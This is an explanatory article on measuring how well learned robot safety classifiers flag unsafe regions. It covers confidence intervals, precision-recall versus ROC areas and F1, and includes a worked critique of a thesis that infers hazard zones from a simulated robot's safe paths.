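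$$\frac{\hat r+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

If the classifier catches 27 out of 30 unsafe states, the Wilson interval for recall runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, so the classifier may be missing anywhere from one unsafe state in thirty to one in four. With 270 out of 300, the interval narrows to between 0.86 and 0.93. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat r \pm z\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)/n}$, works badly with so few states as 30. Its upper limit for 27 out of 30 is above 1, and for 30 out of 30 it has zero width, which wrongly implies that recall is exactly 1. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 starts at 0.89.

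Ayotunde and colleagues ran a second test on recordings of a four-legged robot that sometimes got stuck in forest undergrowth. Only 22 of the 164 windows in the test set are unsafe. They trained their classifier 30 times with different random seeds and report a mean recall of 0.776, with a standard deviation of 0.152. Every run was tested on the same 22 unsafe windows, so this spread comes from training. The small number of unsafe windows adds further uncertainty. A recall of 17 out of 22, which is close to the mean, has a Wilson interval of 0.57 to 0.90. That interval is probably too narrow, because several windows may come from the same entrapment.

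When test states are clustered like this or weighted, resampling gives a better interval. CAWCR describes the general procedure, bootstrapping, which draws 1,000 new samples of the same size from the test results, computes precision and recall for each, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. For a robot, the tester should draw whole runs instead of single states, so that states from one crash stay together. If the test had only three crashes, the bootstrap is unreliable too, and it is more honest to report that number.

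### Precision-recall curves, ROC curves and the areas under them

So far the classifier has had a fixed threshold, the score above which it flags a state. A precision-recall curve shows precision and recall at every threshold. An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate. Many papers reduce each curve to the area under it, called AUPRC for the precision-recall curve and AUROC for the ROC curve. AUROC is the probability that a random unsafe state gets a higher score than a random safe one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC equal to the prevalence of unsafe states.

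The best-known argument for precision-recall curves is in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015). In one of the paper's simulations, a classifier found 500 of 1,000 positives at a false-alarm rate of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, that meant 160 false alarms and a precision of 76%, but with 10,000 negatives there were 1,600 false alarms and precision fell to 24%. The ROC curve was the same in both cases, so a reader who looked only at it could easily have missed the drop in precision.

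They also reassessed several programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules. On a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106. RNAmicro therefore ranked above MiRFinder by AUROC but below it by AUPRC, and its high AUROC did not show how many false alarms a user would have to sort through.

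McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to a stronger claim, that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models whenever one class is rare. They found 424 papers that make this claim, 167 of them without any citation. Their own analysis starts by writing both areas in terms of the false-alarm rate. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen unsafe state, F(t) the false-alarm rate with the threshold at t, and A(t) the share of all states flagged at that threshold. Then

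$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[F(t)\big],\qquad \text{AUPRC}=1-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{A(t)}\right] .$$

Dividing by A(t) gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where the classifier flags few states. In a comparison of models on one test set, the two areas differ because of this weighting, not because the unsafe class is rare.

AUPRC can barely change when a correction shrinks an over-wide unsafe region. Suppose a classifier ranks ten test states by score, from highest to lowest, and the two unsafe states are in 2nd and 10th place. Swapping either the top two states or the bottom two corrects one mistake and raises AUROC from 0.44 to 0.50. AUPRC, calculated as the mean of the precision at the two unsafe states, rises from 0.35 to 0.60 for the top swap but only to 0.36 for the bottom swap. Yet if the robot has to avoid both unsafe states, only the bottom swap makes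 the flagged region smaller. The classifier must flag all ten states in the original ranking and after the top swap, but only nine after the bottom swap.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that AUROC is preferable where misses have serious consequences, which would include most safety classifiers. That advice is better than choosing by AUPRC out of habit, but AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use in a safety classifier, such as one with a recall of 20%. A more direct method is to fix recall at the level the job requires, say 95%, and compare false-alarm rates there. On a given set of test states with recall fixed, precision falls whenever the false-alarm rate rises, so both rank classifiers in the same order and the choice between AUROC and AUPRC no longer matters. McDermott and colleagues don't object to showing the curves, which they treat as a way to communicate results.

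Overall AUPRC may also mislead when testers pool several environments. In a simulation with two groups, where 5% and 1% of cases were positive, repeatedly choosing changes that raised the overall AUPRC mostly improved the scores for the 5% group. In one version, the scores for the 1% group got worse. Results on real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. If a robot works in both a cluttered workshop and a nearly empty corridor, it is still safer to compute the results for each place separately.

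### Why F1 can hide an over-wide region

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), and papers often use it as the headline result. It depends on prevalence, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, makes explicit:

$$F_1=\frac{2R}{2R+\dfrac{1-p}{p}\,F+(1-R)} .$$

Like precision, F1 can be recalculated for a common prevalence by replacing p with p₀. Otherwise, a difference in prevalence can change even which of two classifiers scores higher, as Brabec and colleagues point out for commonly used measures in general. For example, at a prevalence of 10%, a cautious classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.77, against 0.71 for a less cautious one with 60% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. At a prevalence of 1%, the less cautious classifier has the higher F1, 0.46 against 0.26, although it still misses four in ten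 unsafe states.

F1 cannot distinguish an unsafe region that is too wide from one that is too narrow, because swapping precision and recall leaves it unchanged. A classifier with 25% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 0.39, and so does one with 90% precision and 25% recall. The first has a size ratio (recall divided by precision) of 3.6, so its region is far too large, while the second has a ratio of 0.28, so its region is far too small. IoU has the same symmetry. There is little point in reporting both IoU and F1, since each can be calculated from the other using F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU).

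Macro-averaged F1 is the average of the F1 scores on the safe and unsafe classes, so both classes count equally. The safe class nearly always has a high F1, because almost every state is safe and easy to recognise. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.97 on the safe class and 0.03 on the unsafe class, for a macro average of 0.50. A classifier that flags nothing also gets 0.50, even though it finds none of the unsafe states and the first classifier finds nine out of ten.

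### When a small widening closes a route

Even with exact counts and uniform test states, measuring error by area can obscure the error that most affects the robot. Suppose two round hazards each have a radius of 0.3 m and their centres are 0.8 m apart, which leaves a gap of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 m. If the classifier widens each disc by 0.088 m, an amount derived later from one common cause of excess width, the gap shrinks to 0.8 − 0.776 = 0.024 m. A robot that can't hold its course to within about a centimetre can no longer get through, and a route planner that divides the floor into 5 cm squares may miss the gap.

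The scores are a poor guide to how much the gap between the discs has narrowed. Recall is 100%, precision is 60%, the size ratio is 1.67 and IoU is 0.60. All four would be the same if the extra area lay entirely on the outer sides of the discs, as a half-ring about 0.16 m wide on each, but the gap would still be 0.2 m wide. Widening the discs evenly by 0.1 m instead of 0.088 m closes the gap completely, yet IoU falls only from 0.60 to 0.56.

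The tester therefore has to check routes as well as states. The tester can, for example, choose pairs of starting points and destinations and run the route planner twice, once with the true unsafe region and once with the flagged one. The tester then counts the pairs that have a route only in the first run, which are the ones the classifier has cut off, and measures how much longer the routes become for pairs connected in both runs.

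### The figures to report

A reader can work out most of the measures above from the four counts, provided that the report also describes how the tester drew the test states. For the workshop classifier, a sufficient set would be:

| Figure | Workshop classifier |
|---|---|
| Test states and how the tester drew them | 1,000, uniform over the floor |
| Prevalence | 5% |
| Recall, with interval | 45 of 50: 0.90 (0.79 to 0.96) |
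| Precision, with interval | 45 of 180: 0.25 (0.19 to 0.32) |
| False-alarm rate | 135 of 950: 0.14 |
| Size ratio | 3.6 |
| Intersection over union | 0.24 |
| Precision at a stated reference prevalence | 0.06 at 1% |
| Routes lost, of those tested | needs the planner, not the counts |

The intervals assume that the test states are independent. States from the same run usually aren't, so recall should appear with the number of separate runs that contain an unsafe state. If the threshold is not yet fixed, a precision-recall curve is also useful, with the robot's current threshold marked on it.

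## A worked case: hazards inferred from a robot's safe paths

*Learning Constraints in Robot Trajectories* (Tortoioli, 2022), a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino, reports enough figures to apply these measures to a learned constraint. Tortoioli trained a simulated robot, kept only the runs in which it never entered a hazard, and fitted a logical formula to the area those runs covered. Everything outside that area counted as unsafe, although the data contained no unsafe states. Precision on the unsafe class was lower than recall, and she concluded that the regions marked unsafe were a bit too wide. The study is small, with three robots in each of three environments, and her results clearly support that conclusion in only one environment.

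### Recording the safe paths

She built the environments with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks for measuring how well agents satisfy safety constraints during training. A small robot drives across a square floor towards a goal. Each time it arrives, a new goal appears at a random place, until 1,000 steps have passed. The robot can drive through the hazards, which stay in the same place throughout training. The lengths below are in the simulator's units.

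| Environment | Floor | Hazards | Side of each hazard | Share of the floor that is hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hazards | 3 × 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 12% |
| Five hazards | 3 × 3 | 5 | 0.4 | 8.9% |
| Ten hazards | 5 × 5 | 10 | 0.4 | 6.4% |

The last column is the prevalence of unsafe states among test points spread evenly over the floor. It follows from the other three columns if the hazards don't overlap.

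Each robot trained for 10 million steps with PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that adjusts its penalty on cost during training to keep the average cost within a limit, here 5 per run. Each step inside a hazard added a cost of 100 times the robot's distance from the edge, so a single step 0.05 inside the edge was enough to reach the limit.

Tortoioli then ran each trained robot 500 more times, recorded its position every five steps and discarded every run with a violation. On average, 63% to 70% of the runs had no violations, which left roughly 63,000 to 70,000 safe positions per robot. Because starting points and goals were random, these positions covered the floor much better than positions from one repeated route would. However, a single step in a hazard removed all 200 positions from that run, even though most of them were safe.

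### From safe positions to a formula

The method for fitting the formula goes back to INCAL, which Kolb, Teso and colleagues, in *Learning SMT(LRA) Constraints using SMT Solvers*, designed for data with both allowed and forbidden examples. INCAL describes the allowed area by clauses that must all hold, and each clause is a list of inequalities of which at least one must hold. For a hazard that stretches from 1 to 1.6 in *x* and from 2 to 2.6 in *y*, one clause is enough:

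$$x\le 1\;\lor\; x\ge 1.6\;\lor\; y\le 2\;\lor\; y\ge 2.6 .$$

The clause is false only inside the rectangle. Each clause therefore marks one convex region as unsafe, so ten separate hazards need ten clauses.

A solver looks for numbers that make the formula fit the examples. INCAL starts with a few examples, checks the resulting formula on the rest, adds some of the examples the formula misclassifies, and repeats. If no formula of the current size fits, INCAL allows more clauses or inequalities. Starting with a small formula and few examples keeps the formula simple and leaves most of the data out of the solver's input. Using less data matters because the problem is NP-complete, so solving time can grow very fast with the problem's size.

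*Learning Weighted Model Integration Distributions* (Morettin, Kolb and colleagues, 2020) extends INCAL to data with only allowed examples. (Positive-unlabelled learning, a related approach, also has unlabelled examples.) The extended version, INCAL+, generates the forbidden examples by putting a box around every safe example and treating the space outside all the boxes as forbidden. The boxes must be large enough to join up across safe ground but small enough not to cover the hazards.

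Tortoioli sets their size from the data. For each safe position she finds the distance to its nearest neighbour, and she takes the largest of these distances:

$$d=\max_i\,\min_{j\ne i}\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert .$$

Each box extends θ = μd from its centre in every direction, where μ is a multiplier that starts at 1.5. She then draws as many candidate points across the floor as there are safe positions, and labels those outside every box as unsafe. She gives the solver the safe positions and the invented unsafe points, and accepts a formula if the number of errors it makes is at most 20% of the number of safe positions. If the solver succeeds, she shrinks the boxes and tries again, and if it runs out of time, she enlarges them.

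The original INCAL+ uses the average distance to the nearest neighbour, not the largest. For 200 points placed uniformly at random in a square with a side of 1.5, the average is about 0.05 and the largest about 0.14. With the largest distance as *d* and μ = 1.5, each box extends 0.21 from its centre. If the robot had driven along all four sides of a hazard 0.4 wide, the boxes would cover the hazard completely, and no invented point could fall inside it. Halving μ once would leave a core about 0.19 wide uncovered. A single isolated position can make *d* larger still, because *d* is the largest of the nearest-neighbour distances. Large boxes therefore tend to make the flagged region too small.

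They also make its position uncertain. There are no examples in the strip between the last safe position and the first invented point, so the formula's boundary can run anywhere in it. The solver searches for a formula that fits, not the best one, so nothing keeps the boundary near the middle of the strip, and a patch can easily end up shifted to one side.

Morettin and colleagues assume that the safe examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the boxes cover slightly more than the truly safe area. Positions along a robot's path aren't independent, although drawing them at random from hundreds of runs reduces the dependence. They warn that a formula that fits the examples more tightly isn't necessarily better, and recommend using a validation set to choose between candidate formulas.

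### Splitting the floor

Tortoioli first fitted one formula to the whole floor, using between 500 and 2,000 positions, and scored it by macro-averaged F1. Depending on the number of positions, the average score over three robots was between 0.64 and 0.77 with three hazards, between 0.55 and 0.59 with five, and between 0.48 and 0.52 with ten. A classifier that flags nothing would score about 0.48 with ten hazards. More data didn't reliably help, because each extra position gave the solver more work.

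She then tried the method on simpler test floors with few hazards and 200 safe positions spread evenly. It worked well there, so she divided the original floors into squares and fitted a separate formula in each one, again with 200 positions. The two smaller floors became four squares with sides of 1.5, and the larger floor became 16 squares with sides of 1.25. Macro-averaged F1 rose by 0.21 on average.

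She split the floor into squares because the solver couldn't handle many hazards at once. The split also improves coverage, because every square gets 200 positions however rarely the robot goes there. For example, a patch in a quiet square might receive 0.1% of all visits, and the whole square 2%. If she had drawn 3,200 positions from the whole floor, the chance of getting none from the patch would have been 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%. The patch accounts for 5% of the visits to its own square, so 200 draws from that square would almost always include it.

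### How a gap in the data becomes a flagged patch

The split doesn't help when visits are uneven inside a square. If a safe patch receives a share *q* of the visits to its square, the chance that *n* independent draws include none of them is

$$(1-q)^n .$$

A sample of 200 draws has a 13% chance of missing a patch that receives 1% of the visits, and an 82% chance of missing one that receives 0.1%. Many such gaps would therefore be places that the robot visited but the sample missed. The squares of the three-hazard floor had an average of about 17,000 recorded positions each, so a patch with 0.1% of a square's visits would have about 17. Those positions would show that the patch was safe, but the solver would usually receive none of them.

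A safe patch that the sample misses doesn't always lead to a false alarm, because boxes around nearby positions can cover it. Suppose the boxes extend 0.1 from their centres, and the sample has no positions inside a safe square patch 0.3 wide but has positions along all its sides. The boxes reach 0.1 inwards from each side and leave a 0.1 × 0.1 core uncovered. With 200 candidates spread over a square with a side of 1.5, at least one falls in that core about 59% of the time and becomes an invented unsafe point.

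The risk is higher in a corner of the floor, where the robot can pass the same patch on only two sides. The boxes then leave a core of 0.2 × 0.2, and the chance of an invented unsafe point rises to 97%. Tortoioli argued, for a similar reason, that the method could wrongly flag the corners of a square area as unsafe, because the robot probably drives in curves and leaves few positions there.

Her validation step couldn't reliably correct this. To choose between formulas with different box sizes, she drew a second sample, twice as large as the training sample, from the same safe runs. For each formula, she added the share of the new positions that it flagged and the share of the area outside the boxes around those positions that it accepted as safe. She chose the formula with the lowest total.

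This score favours the same mistake, because a formula that correctly classifies a safe corner as safe scores worse than one that flags it as unsafe when the second sample also contains nothing from that corner. If a patch receives 0.1% of the visits to its square, there is a 55% chance that both samples miss it. Only the final test could count the flagged corner as a false alarm, because it used 50,000 points sampled across the floor and labelled from the known hazard positions.

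### Which regions were too wide

Tortoioli treats safe as the positive class, so unsafe is the negative class in her results. The first two rows below are her averages over three robots. The rest follow from these averages and the stated layouts, assuming the test points were spread evenly.

| | Three hazards | Five hazards | Ten hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on the unsafe class | 0.781 | 0.722 | 0.847 |
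| Precision on the unsafe class | 0.734 | 0.645 | 0.547 |
| Size ratio | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.55 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Highest IoU possible at that size | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| False-alarm rate | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Precision at a prevalence of 12% | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

With three hazards, the flagged region was only 6% larger than the hazards. A region of that size could have had an IoU of 0.94, but this one reached 0.61, so nearly all of the error was displacement. The formula missed 22% of the hazard area and flagged a slightly larger area of safe floor. The region with five hazards was similar, with a little more excess. Tortoioli suspected that the regions were off-centre as well as too wide, and on these two floors being off-centre was by far the larger fault.

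Only the ten-hazard region was clearly too wide. It covered 55% more floor than the hazards, which alone would limit the IoU to 0.65. The region was also displaced, which lowered the IoU to 0.50. It still missed 15% of the hazard area, and simply shrinking it would probably miss more, because part of it was in the wrong place.

Most of the fall in precision from 0.734 to 0.547 reflects rarer hazards rather than a worse classifier. Hazards filled only about half as much of the ten-hazard floor as of the other floor. If they had filled 12% of both, the classifier for the ten-hazard floor would have had a precision of about 0.71. The share of the safe floor lost to false alarms rose only from 3.9% to 4.8%.

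That comparison assumes false alarms are spread over the safe floor. If they all lay in rims around the hazards, the fall would mean the rims had grown. The floors with five and ten hazards allow a rough check because their hazards are the same size. Between them, the safe floor per hazard grew by 43%, from 1.64 to 2.34 square units. The falsely flagged area per hazard grew by 76%, from 0.064 to 0.112. The extra floor could explain more than half of that growth, but not all of it.

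### Figures in the thesis that disagree

The calculations for the ten-hazard floor depend on which description of it is right. Tortoioli's text and pictures show ten hazards with a side of 0.4, but her layout table lists three with a side of 0.6, which would fill only 4.3% of the floor. The text is more credible, because she attributes the failure of the first attempt to the difficulty of representing ten separate zones. The scores also fit the text better. Four of the nine formulas from that attempt scored exactly 0.480, and a classifier that flags nothing would score 0.483 with the layout in the text and 0.489 with the layout in the table.

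Neither matches exactly, and a score of 0.480 would require a prevalence of about 7.7%. The conclusion about precision holds in each case. The ten-hazard classifier has a raw precision of 0.547. At a common prevalence of 12%, its precision would be 0.78 if the table is right and 0.66 if the prevalence was 7.7%.

Her overall F1 scores don't match her class figures either. For five and ten hazards, the recall, precision and layout imply a macro-averaged F1 of about 0.82, but she reports 0.771 and 0.769. For three hazards, the gap is only about 0.01. The figures would agree only if hazards filled 29% of the five-hazard floor and 22% of the ten-hazard floor, far more than in any layout she describes. The size ratio and IoU don't depend on the overall score, but at least one reported figure must be wrong, so small differences between the environments mean little.

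The shape of the hazards is uncertain too. Tortoioli describes them as squares, but in *engine.py*, the file with Safety Gym's standard settings, a hazard's size is its radius, which makes it a disc. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor suite, adds a cost whenever the robot's distance from the centre is at most the hazard's size, and her cost formula has the same form. However, she modified the environment files, so her hazards may have been square.

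If the simulator penalized the robot only inside discs while the test counted squares as hazards, the robot could cross the corners of the squares without penalty. A disc fills 79% of the square around it, so a formula that recovered the discs perfectly would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 79%. This kind of mismatch might explain part of the missed hazard area, but not the false alarms.

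### Was uneven data the cause?

Tortoioli attributes the excess width to unevenly distributed training data. The gap calculation shows how that could happen. The ten-hazard floor offers some support, since at least six of its 16 squares contained no hazard's centre. In a square without any hazard, every invented unsafe point comes from a gap in the data, and everything the formula flags is a false alarm.

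Uneven paths are less convincing as a general explanation because errors also occurred in her test with evenly spread positions. On the simple floors, where coverage was as even as random sampling allows, macro-averaged F1 was about 0.87. With real paths on the three-hazard floor, it was 0.848. If hazards filled a similar share of the simple floors, even coverage would raise F1 on the unsafe class by only a few hundredths, and most of the error would remain. The comparison is loose because the layouts differed. She also reports no separate precision or recall for the simple floors, so even coverage may have reduced false alarms but increased misses.

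The 20% error tolerance is a plausible alternative explanation for the false alarms. It allowed the solver to get 40 examples wrong in each square. The false alarms covered 4% to 5% of the safe floor, which would be only eight to ten of the 200 safe positions if visits were spread evenly, so the tolerance was large enough to permit all of them. The tolerance also applies to visits rather than area. If 30% of the safe floor in a square received 15% of the visits, a formula could flag that entire part as unsafe and stay within the limit, because it would get only about 30 positions wrong. Uneven data and the tolerance can therefore act together, because the solver can misclassify the few positions that show a rarely visited area to be safe.

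The same tolerance can let a formula miss hazards. If the boxes on the three-hazard floor covered everything except the hazards, about 24 of 200 candidates would become invented unsafe points, and a formula could miss nearly all of them and still pass. In the first attempt on the ten-hazard floor, with 1,000 positions, the limit was 200 errors, but the hazards would have contained only about 64 of 1,000 candidates. Tortoioli attributes that failure to the solver, which couldn't build a formula with enough clauses in the time allowed. It seems at least as likely that those clauses were sometimes unnecessary, because a formula that flagged almost nothing was acceptable. Kolb and colleagues designed the original INCAL for labels without errors and mention exceptions only as a possible extension.

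A formula with too few clauses can also produce a wide region. Because the search is biased towards simple formulas, it may cover two neighbouring hazards with one patch. Two squares with a side of 0.4 and a gap of 0.2 between them have a total area of 0.32. A single rectangle around both has an area of 0.40, which is 1.25 times as large, and the robot can no longer use the gap. The limit on complexity is a known problem with these methods. *Clustering-Guided SMT(LRA) Learning* (2020) speeds up the search by grouping the data first, with little loss of accuracy. After the split, though, the ten-hazard floor had the fewest hazards per square, about 0.6 compared with 1.25 on the five-hazard floor. If merged hazards were the main cause, the five-hazard region should have had the larger excess.

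The last rival explanation is the distance the robot keeps from hazards. A robot that takes time to stop needs some room to do so, and by discarding every run with a violation, Tortoioli may have removed many of the runs that passed close to a hazard's edge. If the formula flagged an unvisited strip 0.05 wide around a square with a side of 0.4, the size ratio would be about 1.56, nearly the value on the ten-hazard floor.

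But a safety margin can't be the whole explanation. The hazards on the five-hazard floor were the same size, so the same strip would give the same ratio there, yet the actual ratio was 1.12. The robots may have kept different distances on the two floors, since the five hazards were more crowded and left less room. However, a strip around every hazard would also leave recall close to 100%, and the formulas missed 15% to 28% of the hazard area.

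Gaps in the data, probably made worse by the tolerance, are the most plausible cause of the excess on the ten-hazard floor. The other two floors have little excess, and the loose fit between boxes, invented points and solver better explains the displacement there. None of this is firmly established, because no experiment varied the coverage, the tolerance, the number of clauses or the robot's margin on its own.

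### Using the flagged regions to train new robots

Tortoioli then trained new robots in the same layouts with the learned formulas. At each step she checked 32 points on two circles around the robot, one with a radius of about one step and the other twice as wide. She subtracted 0.1 times the share of these points that the formula flagged from the reward, so the penalty began shortly before the robot entered a flagged patch. She kept the original cost for entering a real hazard.

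| | Three hazards | Five hazards | Ten hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a violation, original robots | 69.5% | 62.9% | 70.2% |
| Runs without a violation, new robots | 84.1% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| Change, in percentage points | +14.6 | +15.7 | +8.7 |
| Change in average cost per run | −45% | −50% | −34% |

All nine new robots had more violation-free runs than their predecessors and earned similar reward, after half as many training steps. An imperfect region can therefore still be useful. The formulas missed up to 28% of the hazard area, but a robot that avoids most of a hazard will often avoid the rest, and the original cost still applied to the parts the formulas missed.

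The gain was smallest on the ten-hazard floor, where the region was widest. These results don't show that the excess width was the cause, since that region also had the highest recall and there were only three robots per floor. On the three-hazard floor alone, the gain ranged from 11.5 to 19.4 points.

Larger penalties may have made the false alarms more harmful. In some experiments, Tortoioli raised the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 or 0.5. The robots became even better at avoiding unsafe areas, but the penalty kept them from reaching the goal and made training less stable. She gives no figures for these runs.

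The size of the rewards may explain this. Reaching a goal earned 1 point, and so did each unit of distance covered towards it. Suppose a robot needs 20 steps to cross a falsely flagged patch, and all the positions around the robot are flagged at every step. With a coefficient of 0.1 it loses 2 points by crossing, and with 0.5 it loses 10, so it would do better to give up the goal unless it finds a way round with a smaller penalty. But a large penalty could have the same effect even with a perfect map, if the hazards themselves left only narrow passages.

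Tortoioli knew where the true hazards were but did not train a robot with them in place of the learned formula. The penalty gave the robots advance warning of probable hazards, and a run with the true hazards would have shown how much such warnings can achieve when they are accurate. Without that run, the gain of 8.7 points on the ten-hazard floor could be nearly all that accurate warnings would have achieved, or only a small part of it.

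## Finding out why a region is too wide

Tortoioli's ten-hazard region was too wide, but her experiments couldn't separate the possible causes. An engineer who can retrain the classifier can more easily tell them apart, because the common causes show up differently in the labels and scores. The rarity of unsafe examples, on its own, usually makes the region too small rather than too wide.

### Rare unsafe examples alone shrink the region

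*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) is about agents that learn in a simulator and then make mistakes in the real world because the simulator leaves something out, such as ambulances. A blind spot is a simulator state where the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to the agent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that with only a few blind spots in the data, a model will learn to label every state safe. They give this as a reason for their design, not as a measured result, but it agrees with what Ayotunde and colleagues say about very imbalanced data.

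Suppose a classifier can't distinguish between ten visited states in its training data, and three of them are unsafe. The best estimate of the risk is 30% for each state, so with the usual threshold of 50%, the classifier accepts all ten and misses the three unsafe ones. Flagging all ten would replace three misses with seven false alarms, and ordinary training counts both errors equally. Rare unsafe states seldom form a majority in such a group, so the classifier misses most of those it can't separate from safe ones.

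A model that has learned very little also errs in this direction. The best single score to use for every state is the overall share of unsafe examples, 1.3% in the drone data. If a model is too simple or its training ends early, its scores may stay so close to this value that none reaches 50%.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they combined several labels for the same simulator state. A majority vote mostly predicted "safe" because safe labels were much more common, even though a single correct report of an unacceptable action is enough to make a state a blind spot.

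This gives a quick check for whether rarity could explain a wide region. If the scores are well calibrated, at least half of the states that score above 0.5 are unsafe. A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives a precision of at least 50%, and the size ratio can't exceed 2. The workshop classifier, with a precision of 25%, fails this check. Either something has raised its scores, its threshold is lower than 0.5, or the test states differ from the training states. The engineer can rule out the last possibility by repeating the check on held-out runs collected in the same way as the training data.

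### Extra weight on unsafe examples

Engineers often respond to rare unsafe examples by rebalancing, which means multiplying their weight in training by some number *k* or including each one *k* times. If 5% of the examples are unsafe, k = 19 gives both classes the same total weight. At a state with true risk *p*, the average training loss for a predicted risk *q* is then

$$L(q)=-k\,p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

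Setting the derivative to zero gives the prediction that minimises this loss:

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=k\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The predicted odds are *k* times the true odds, so the prediction reaches 0.5 where the true risk *p* is 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 19, a threshold of 0.5 on the prediction acts like a threshold of 5% on the true risk.

How far this moves the boundary depends on how gradually the risk falls at the edge of the hazard. Take a round hazard of radius *r*, and let the risk at distance *x* from its centre be

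$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(x-r)/s}} .$$

The length *s* describes how blurred the edge is. The risk is 73% at a distance *s* inside the edge, 50% on the edge and 27% at a distance *s* outside it. The blur may come from a noisy position sensor, from chance in how the robot moves, or from an input such as speed that the classifier doesn't receive. The true odds are $e^{-(x-r)/s}$, so the weighted odds equal 1 where

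$$k\,e^{-(x-r)/s}=1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x=r+s\ln k .$$

The boundary therefore moves out by s ln k. For r = 0.3 m, s = 0.03 m and k = 19, the shift is 0.088 m and the flagged disc has 1.68 times the area of the hazard. The same widening almost closed the gap between two hazards in the earlier example. The table gives the size ratio for other values of s and k, with r still 0.3 m.

| Weight *k* | Threshold of 0.5 acts like a true risk of | s = 0.01 m | s = 0.03 m | s = 0.1 m |
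|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 1.09 | 1.30 | 2.14 |
| 19 | 5% | 1.21 | 1.68 | 3.93 |
| 76 | 1.3% | 1.31 | 2.05 | 5.97 |

The shift is proportional to the blur but grows slowly with the weight, so a better position sensor can shrink the region more than a moderate cut in the weight. Small hazards also grow more relative to their size: with a radius of 0.1 m, the same shift of 0.088 m gives a size ratio of about 3.5.

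If the labels are sharp, *s* is close to zero. The risk is 1 inside the hazard and 0 outside, and no weight changes either value, so a flexible classifier's boundary doesn't move. The same weight can therefore be harmless in one environment and double the region in another. But a classifier that is too smooth to follow a sharp edge adds its own blur, and the weight will move the boundary through that blur.

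The robot-arm results of Hu and colleagues fit this pattern fairly well, with *k* as the cost of a miss. A thin rim's area is roughly proportional to its width, so the size ratio minus 1 should be proportional to ln *k*. Dividing that difference by ln *k* gives about 0.13 for each of the three costs above 1. Three points are too few to establish a law, and the samples were denser near the boundary, but a steady outward shift would produce this result.

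In *The Harm of Class Imbalance Corrections for Risk Prediction Models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used simulations in medicine to compare uncorrected logistic regression with three corrections for class imbalance: discarding common cases, duplicating rare ones, and creating artificial rare cases between real ones. All three led to strong overestimates of the risk of the rare outcome, and none improved AUROC. The corrections helped the models catch more of the rare cases, but lowering the threshold of the uncorrected model had much the same effect.

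*The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to a range of machine learning methods. In every simulated scenario, the uncorrected models were calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones, and recalibrating the corrected models didn't always fix their calibration. Both studies concern clinical risk models, where patients with identical measurements can have different outcomes. This resembles a hazard with a very blurred edge, so the findings are less relevant to a robot that knows its position exactly and has to avoid a stairwell.

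An engineer can check whether the weight k is responsible by retraining with k = 1 and a few larger values. If it is, the boundary will move out roughly in step with ln k. Without retraining, the engineer can collect held-out states with scores near 50% and count how many are unsafe. With k = 19, about 5% of them should be. A later section explains how to undo the weight's effect on the odds.

An engineer may want to flag states with a true risk of 5% if a fall would destroy the robot, but that threshold should come from a judgment about acceptable risk. With balanced weights, it depends on the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, which may depend only on how long someone recorded data.

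### Unsafe labels on harmless steps

Copying a run's label to every state in the run causes trouble. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) analyses this case in detail. The method divides a recorded run into segments, and an evaluator marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. Each state then receives its segment's label, and a classifier learns from the individual states.

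Let *G* be how often a state and action appear in segments labelled safe, and *B* how often they appear in segments labelled unsafe. The best estimate of the probability that they are safe is

$$\frac{G}{G+B},$$

and the classifier flags them when this is below one half. A truly unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so with enough data the classifier flags all of them. A safe state is a false alarm if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. All the error is therefore excess width, and Chirra and colleagues prove that it is guaranteed to be zero only if each segment is a single step.

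Suppose every run in the workshop starts at the door, and 60 of 100 runs end on the oil. If each run is one segment, the door gets 60 unsafe labels and 40 safe ones, so the classifier flags it as unsafe. This method would do very badly on the datasets of Keswani and colleagues in which almost every trajectory contains a violation. Chirra and colleagues had the same problem in a driving simulator. An untrained policy was so unsafe that long segments would all have been labelled unsafe, so they asked for feedback on every step.

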